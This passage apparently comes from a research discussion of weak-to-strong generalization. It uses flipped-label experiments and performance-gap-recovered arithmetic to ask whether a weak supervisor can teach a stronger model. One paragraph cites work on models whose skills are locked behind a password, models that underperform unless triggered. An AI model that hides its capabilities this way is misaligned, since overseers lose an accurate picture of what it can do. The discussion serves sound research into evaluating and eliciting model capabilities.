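Flipping the labels rules out the possibility that a student succeeds only because it hardly responds to training. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student starts at 95%, which is also its ceiling. On ordinary labels, an unresponsive student stays near 95%, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is close to 1. On flipped labels, the same student stays near 5%, for a PGR of (5 − 70)/(95 − 70), or −2.6. A student that reaches 85% on flipped labels has a PGR of 0.6, and it must have followed the supervisor's rule while ignoring many of its errors.

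Weak labels can provide enough evidence for the flip. If the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the student's, a swapped weak label agrees with the reverse of the student's rating 68% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05). Each label then gives about 0.39 bits of evidence on average. The idealised learner that started at odds of 1 to 999 would need about 25 such labels to reach even odds, compared with about 3 accurate ones.

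The weak supervisor's labels need to supply only the swap between positive and negative, so a high performance gap recovered (PGR) on the flipped task doesn't show that a weak supervisor can teach a stronger model to judge sentiment. Pretraining leakage also remains a problem, because the model may have learned f, the original sentiment function, from ordinary reviews on the web.

A low PGR is also hard to interpret. When Greenblatt and colleagues took models with skills hidden behind a password and trained them on answers from the weaker Llama-7B, the models outperformed Llama-7B but often did far worse than they could with the password. Weak supervision had recovered only part of a skill the models already had. A student that does poorly on flipped weak labels may likewise have f in full.

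If the flipped student does much worse than the ordinary one, some of the ordinary student's success probably came from its starting answers, not just the features behind them. This helps in interpreting the many weak-to-strong results on familiar tasks. But testing whether weak supervision can build a competence requires a student that lacks f, such as the model that learned ordinary and flipped labels equally slowly, and a supervisor that has at least some of f.
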